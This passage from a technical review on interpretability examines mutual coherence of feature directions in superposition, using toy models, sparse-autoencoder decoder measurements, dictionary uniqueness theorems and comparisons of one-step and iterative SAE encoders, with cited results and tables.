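| Every support | Taken from eight orthonormal bases | 4,096 |
| Every support, lower limit | Any columns and probes | about 1,450 |

Most of the gap between 2,500 and 66,000 dimensions comes from using random columns and from bounding every overlap by the largest. With 66,000 dimensions, each of the 32,000 features could have its own. Applying Vompa's probability bound to every set of 20 features and every pattern of signs lowers the figure to 31,000, which is still nearly one dimension per feature. But columns from eight suitably chosen orthonormal bases in 4,096 dimensions, the width of a mid-sized language model, have μ = 1/64, so their worst error at k = 20 is at most 0.31. A uniform guarantee for linear readout is therefore possible at that width.

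Vompa tested the theory by simulation, with k from 2 to 24, n from 512 to 4,096, d from 64 to 512 and tolerances ε from 0.1 to 0.9. For each combination, 40,000 trials drew random columns, set k random coefficients to 1 and recorded how often any readout missed by more than ε. Vompa compared these failure rates with an estimate that treats the interference as normally distributed, using only settings with at least 100 failures. The estimate became accurate as failures grew rare. In the worked example, it requires about 2,100 dimensions, compared with 2,500 under the proven bound, so the bound is not very loose.

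As with the earlier guarantees for random matrices, the probability δ is over the draw of the whole dictionary, so the bound does not certify any particular trained matrix. It is informative about a single random dictionary, because in expectation at most a fraction δ of supports fail. In a trained dictionary, however, the columns may depend on which features occur together.

That dependence can remove the cancellation the bound relies on. Suppose 20 features are active with coefficient 1, and each of their columns has a cosine of 0.1 with the column of a related but absent feature. The interference on the absent feature is then 2, four times the tolerance. With random columns in 2,500 dimensions, it would typically be about 0.09. Better probes might remove much of the interference, particularly if the overlaps come from one shared direction, but Vompa's theorem covers only readout with A's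 own columns.

Vompa says networks typically operate in the fixed-support case, but calls the connection to language models speculative. One could test this connection by measuring the interference on combinations of features that occur in real text, but this requires knowing the features. Vompa also proposes an SAE that refines its estimate over several steps, but this is no longer linear readout.

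### Transpose and pseudoinverse in a toy network

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) use a small network to test how much residual overlap degrades performance. The network uses 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which two are active on average. Training minimises the mean fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors heavily. In one version, a fixed random matrix represents the inputs as nearly orthogonal unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions. The neurons read from and write to that space, and the transpose of the matrix reads out the results, so each feature's own vector is its probe.

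The vectors overlap slightly, with typical cosines of about 0.03. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim retrained the network with the pseudoinverse instead of the transpose, which removes all overlap from the readout. The loss changed by less than 1 per cent, and the errors were spread over the features in the same way.

The experiment is weak evidence that overlap does little harm. With 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, the embedding isn't in superposition. The weights that write to the space are also trainable, so the network can adjust them to cancel the overlaps exactly. The versions with and without overlap can therefore compute the same functions, and the experiment mainly shows that training finds an equally good solution in either case.

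With 100 features in 50 dimensions, overlaps are unavoidable and the written values can't cancel all of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained this version with the transpose and measured how unevenly the error fell across features, using the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. This ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.20. It was 0.06 in a larger network with 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons. They didn't repeat the pseudoinverse comparison at these sizes, where it would have been more informative.

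## Coherence of feature directions in toy models and sparse autoencoders

Outside toy models, nobody knows the feature directions, so researchers measure the coherence of a substitute. Guha used token embeddings, but researchers more commonly use the decoder matrix of an SAE, which is only an estimate of the feature directions.

### Toy models with known features

The best-known toy model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). It stores sparse, non-negative features and has the same form as Liu, Liu and Gore's model, with one learned matrix for both compression and readout and a ReLU at the end. With five features in two dimensions, the model keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest when features are common. As features become rarer, it stores four as two pairs of opposite vectors, and then all five as a regular pentagon.

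Opposite vectors have μ = 1, the worst possible value, so coherence provides no guarantee for them. The model can still recover either member of an opposite pair when the other is absent, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. The pentagon has μ = 0.81, the lowest possible value for five vectors in a plane (they cannot attain the Welch bound of 0.61), while five random vectors typically have a μ of about 0.99. For non-negative features and this decoder, the largest positive cosine is more informative than μ. It is 0 for the opposite pairs and 0.31 for the pentagon.

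Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved a large, symmetric version of the model with separate matrices for compression and readout. All features are equally important, and each is active with probability p and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The product of the two matrices is an n × n matrix W, whose row i contains the responses of feature i's probe to every feature.

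In one trained model with 512 features and p = 4.5 per cent, the diagonal entries of W were 1.29 ± 0.01, the biases were about −0.18, and the off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero. Without interference, the model outputs 1.29x − 0.18 for a feature of value x, or zero if x is below about 0.14. This suppresses small interference on absent features but distorts the values of those present.

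As n grew, the rows of W became statistically alike, and the interference on each feature approached a normal distribution. With the diagonal scaled to 1, Cowsik and colleagues prove that its variance is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(n/d − 1).

The first factor is the variance of a single feature. The second is the smallest possible average, over rows, of the sum of squared off-diagonal entries, and equals n − 1 times the square of the Welch bound. A matrix attains the minimum only if W is symmetric and has d equal non-zero eigenvalues. Cowsik and colleagues built such a matrix from randomly chosen rows of a Hadamard matrix, and its loss matched that of the trained models. (A plot of its entries looks like a Persian rug.)

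The trained models therefore pack their features about as well as possible on average, as Liu, Liu and Gore found for the more frequent features in their toy model. But the average gives little information about μ. The table compares a Persian rug matrix, which has 256 features in 40 dimensions, to two references of the same size.

| n = 256, d = 40 | Mean squared overlap | μ | Largest k that μ guarantees |
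|---|---|---|---|
| Welch bound | 0.0212 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Persian rug, random rows | 0.0212 | about 0.45 | 1 |
| Random columns | 0.0250 | about 0.60 | 1 |

Some choices of Hadamard rows give two features identical columns, so μ is 1 even though the mean squared overlap is still exactly the minimum. This does not seem to happen in the trained models. Cowsik and colleagues tested whether a few large entries dominate any row of W, and the statistic they used fell towards zero as n grew. If n/d is fixed, this means the largest overlap must shrink too.

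### Published measurements on SAE decoders

The coherence μ of an SAE decoder is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder vectors. Papers often report other statistics under similar names. For example, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use μ for the mean squared cosine over all pairs. Their bound on the side effects of changing one feature depends on this mean rather than the maximum.

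Miller and colleagues fine-tuned four TopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents (a latent is one entry of the SAE's sparse estimate). A TopK SAE keeps the K largest responses and sets the rest to zero; here K = 20. Three of the SAEs had a penalty on squared overlaps, each at a different strength. For each SAE, they repeatedly drew 1,024 active latents and summed the squared cosines over all pairs. The sum was highest without the penalty and fell steadily as the penalty rose. They conclude that features don't tend towards orthogonality unless training forces them to.

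That conclusion requires a comparison with random directions. For 1,024 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the sum would be about 227, and only an unpenalised value well above this would show that training pulls latents together. The penalty also can't push the dictionary as a whole far below the random baseline. The mean squared cosine is 0.00043 for 65,536 random vectors in this space, and no arrangement of that many vectors can reduce it below 0.00042.

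Miller and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model around each SAE and found no significant difference in accuracy on school maths problems. A model can therefore learn to work with a more orthogonal dictionary, but this does not show whether its original features were that orthogonal.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues used the Babel function to measure the coherence of SAE dictionaries. They trained SAEs with 1,000 latents on raw pixels from MNIST images of handwritten digits instead of on network activations. Among SAEs with an ordinary one-step encoder, the ReLU design learned the most coherent dictionary and TopK the least. The ReLU latents resembled whole digits, which overlap more than the pen strokes the other designs learned. They trained every SAE on the same data, so the differences in coherence came from the design.

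### Overlap among latents that are active together

The Babel function of a whole dictionary includes pairs of latents that may never be active on the same input, so Costa and colleagues also computed it for sets of latents that were active together. They compared ordinary SAEs with their own design, MP-SAE, whose encoder uses matching pursuit. Matching pursuit works like orthogonal matching pursuit but doesn't refit earlier coefficients.

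MP-SAE learned more coherent dictionaries than ordinary SAEs, but the latents it used together overlapped less. This was true on MNIST and on activations from four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, with 25 times as many latents as dimensions (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025, by the same group).

Some of this low overlap follows from the algorithm. After matching pursuit picks a latent, the residual is orthogonal to it. If another latent has a cosine of 0.9 with the first, its inner product with the residual is at most 0.44 times the residual's length, so the encoder is unlikely to pick it next. An MP-SAE would therefore tend to use well-separated latents even if the network's co-occurring features overlapped heavily.

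Low overlap within the active set makes the coefficients stable once the set is known. Finding the set is harder because it also depends on the inactive latents, as in Tropp's exact recovery condition. Suppose a dictionary contains two nearly identical latents that are never active together. The overlap among active latents can be low on every input, but a little noise in y is enough to make the encoder activate the wrong one.

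### Why decoder coherence may differ from the network's

An SAE is trained to recover the network's features, so it is circular to use the coherence of its decoder to argue that those features are recoverable.

Errors in the learned dictionary can raise or lower the estimated μ. If the SAE learns the same feature twice, or splits it into several nearly parallel latents, the estimate rises towards 1 even when the true directions are orthogonal. If it misses one of the two most similar features, the estimate can be too low. Latents that never activate may stay close to their random starting directions, which pulls average overlaps towards those of random vectors.

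Training for sparsity can make learned directions overlap even when the true feature directions are orthogonal. Suppose "dog" and "leash" have orthogonal unit vectors a and b, leash occurs only with dog, and active features always have the value 1. The activations are then either a or a + b. The true dictionary needs two active latents to represent a + b, while a dictionary containing a and (a + b)/√2 needs only one for either input, so training for sparsity tends to produce the second dictionary. Its two vectors have a cosine of 0.71, while the true cosine is 0. Researchers call this kind of error feature absorption.

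*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 20 synthetic concepts with known directions: 11 parents and 9 children belonging to three of those parents. Two standard designs, the ReLU SAE and BatchTopK, aligned the child latents with their parents. The Matryoshka SAE, designed to learn features at several levels of detail, kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true directions lack. MP-SAE reproduced the true overlaps when they were low or moderate, but not when they were high. The other three designs would have given the wrong geometry even when the true concepts overlapped little.

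### When the data determine the dictionary

The circle could be broken by a proof that only one dictionary fits the data. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein gave such a theorem in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries, and a practical way to retrieve them* (2006). It assumes that each signal is exactly Ax for some x with k non-zero entries, and that three conditions hold:

- 2k is less than the spark of A;
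- the data contain at least k + 1 different signals for every possible set of k columns;
- the signals have no accidental dependencies, so k + 1 of them lie in a k-dimensional subspace only if they all use the same k columns, and they then fill that subspace.

Then any other dictionary with n columns that represents all the data exactly, with k non-zero entries per signal, has the same columns as A except for their order, lengths and signs.

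The proof first groups the signals by support. Any k + 1 signals that are linearly dependent must share a support, and together they determine the subspace spanned by its k columns. Doing this for all groups gives one subspace for every set of k columns. Because 2k is below the spark, two such subspaces intersect only in the span of the columns they share. If they share exactly one column, their intersection is a line in that column's direction.

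The second condition requires at least (k + 1) × C(n, k) signals, where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k columns. For 65,536 features and k = 20, this is about 2 × 10⁷⁹. Even k = 2 requires more than six billion. Later theorems, such as one by Agarwal and colleagues (2016), require far fewer signals. However, they assume random supports and a true dictionary that satisfies a form of restricted isometry, which the measurement was supposed to establish.

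More data alone wouldn't satisfy the second condition for real text, because some combinations of features never occur. In the example above, leash never appears without dog, so a second dictionary fits equally well.

If an SAE reproduced its training data exactly and met all three conditions, the theorem would imply that no other dictionary of the same size could reproduce the data with equally sparse codes. However, real SAEs have reconstruction error, and the spark of their decoders is unknown. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries for which even the sparse codes are unique.

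### The same features with different overlaps

Two networks can also store the same features in different arrangements, both of them recoverable. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, trained pairs of small models on identical sparse features with different random seeds. Each model learned a matrix A that compresses the features to d numbers, together with a TopK readout that recovers them. (They call this a supervised SAE, because training uses the true feature values.)

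Both models recovered the features accurately as long as d stayed above roughly k ln(n/k). But a linear regression from one model's activations to the other's fitted less well as the compression increased. If the two models had the same Gram matrix AᵀA, one model's activations would be a rotation of the other's and the fit would be perfect, so the Gram matrices must differ. The two versions of A must also have different null spaces, since otherwise an invertible linear map would relate them and the fit would again be perfect.

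If two features overlap in one network, the cause may be the random seed rather than the features' meaning. For two independent Gaussian matrices, Liu, Issa and colleagues derive an expected similarity between the Gram matrices of about d/(d + n) for n features in d dimensions, which is 0.09 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. All of that similarity comes from the diagonal, where each column is compared with itself. The overlaps between different columns are uncorrelated across the two matrices, although the mutual coherence μ is nearly the same in both. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same μ even if entirely different pairs of features overlap in each.

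The direction a dictionary learns for a feature can also vary between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched the latents of three language-model dictionaries trained with different seeds. One latent, which responds to animal nouns, had a cosine of 0.97 with its counterparts in both other dictionaries. Another had cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79, although the texts that activated it most showed the same pattern in all three dictionaries. A cosine of 0.65 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, so this latent's overlaps with its neighbours could differ greatly between runs.

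### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE can score well on automated interpretability metrics even when the network it was trained on has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared TopK SAEs trained on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs trained on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe each sampled latent, then measured how well the description predicted where the latent was active.

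These scores and the measures of reconstruction were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially with the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell to near chance. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas those in the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

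Low decoder coherence could easily arise in the same way. In a network with random token embeddings, the token vectors are almost orthogonal from the start. For the largest Pythia model, the SAE has 64 times as many latents as there are dimensions, or about 262,000, which is enough for several latents for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An SAE that learned just one direction per token would have a decoder about as incoherent as random vectors. A study that treats low coherence as a sign of learned structure should therefore also measure it in an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the network.

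### One-step and iterative encoders

An SAE may recover features poorly because of the features' geometry or because of its encoder. Costa and colleagues note that an ordinary SAE's one-step encoder has recovery guarantees only for dictionaries with low coherence. More powerful encoders run several steps and use the residual at each step.

Because the geometry of Cowsik and colleagues' toy model is known, it is fairly clear that the decoder limits recovery there. With 32,000 features in 3,200 dimensions, each active with probability 0.001, about 32 are active at once. For feature values between 0 and 1, their bound gives the interference on a one-step readout a standard deviation of at least 0.055. Replacing the ReLU with another function of each response, or with a rule that keeps only some responses, can improve the loss by at most a constant factor. Yet by Ayaz and Rauhut's estimate, ℓ1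 minimisation needs only about 1,030 Gaussian dimensions to recover a fixed vector with 32 active features exactly, with 99 per cent probability.

Vompa compared one-step TopK, MP-SAE and IHT-SAE encoders on real activations from one layer of CLIP and one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. IHT-SAE starts from a TopK estimate, repeatedly corrects all the coefficients using the residual, and keeps the k largest after each correction. All three encoders used k = 32 and four times as many latents as dimensions. The loss columns show how much worse the original model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, averaged over three seeds.

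| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, increase in loss | Qwen3-4B, increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 iterations | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative designs reduced the unexplained variance by about a fifth, and IHT-SAE achieved most of its gain within four iterations. Almost a quarter of the variance remained unexplained with either design.

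The results for Qwen3-4B are less uniform. MP-SAE cut the increase in loss by more than half, but 16 iterations of IHT-SAE did worse than a single step. All the designs explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance, so this measure didn't distinguish them. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large values among the language model's coefficients. Matching pursuit can subtract these before they distort the estimates of smaller ones.

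These comparisons don't isolate the encoder's effect, because each SAE learned its own decoder matrix. MP-SAE might reconstruct better because its search is better, because its dictionary is better, or both. Better reconstruction also doesn't show that the right latents were active, since many different combinations of latents in a coherent dictionary can approximate the same activation.

A cleaner test would freeze one decoder matrix and run every encoder on it, along with ℓ1 minimisation. If the slower methods produced similar active latents but the one-step encoder produced different ones, the one-step encoder would be the likely problem. If the slower methods reached equally sparse reconstructions with different active latents, the decoder matrix would be too ambiguous for those inputs.
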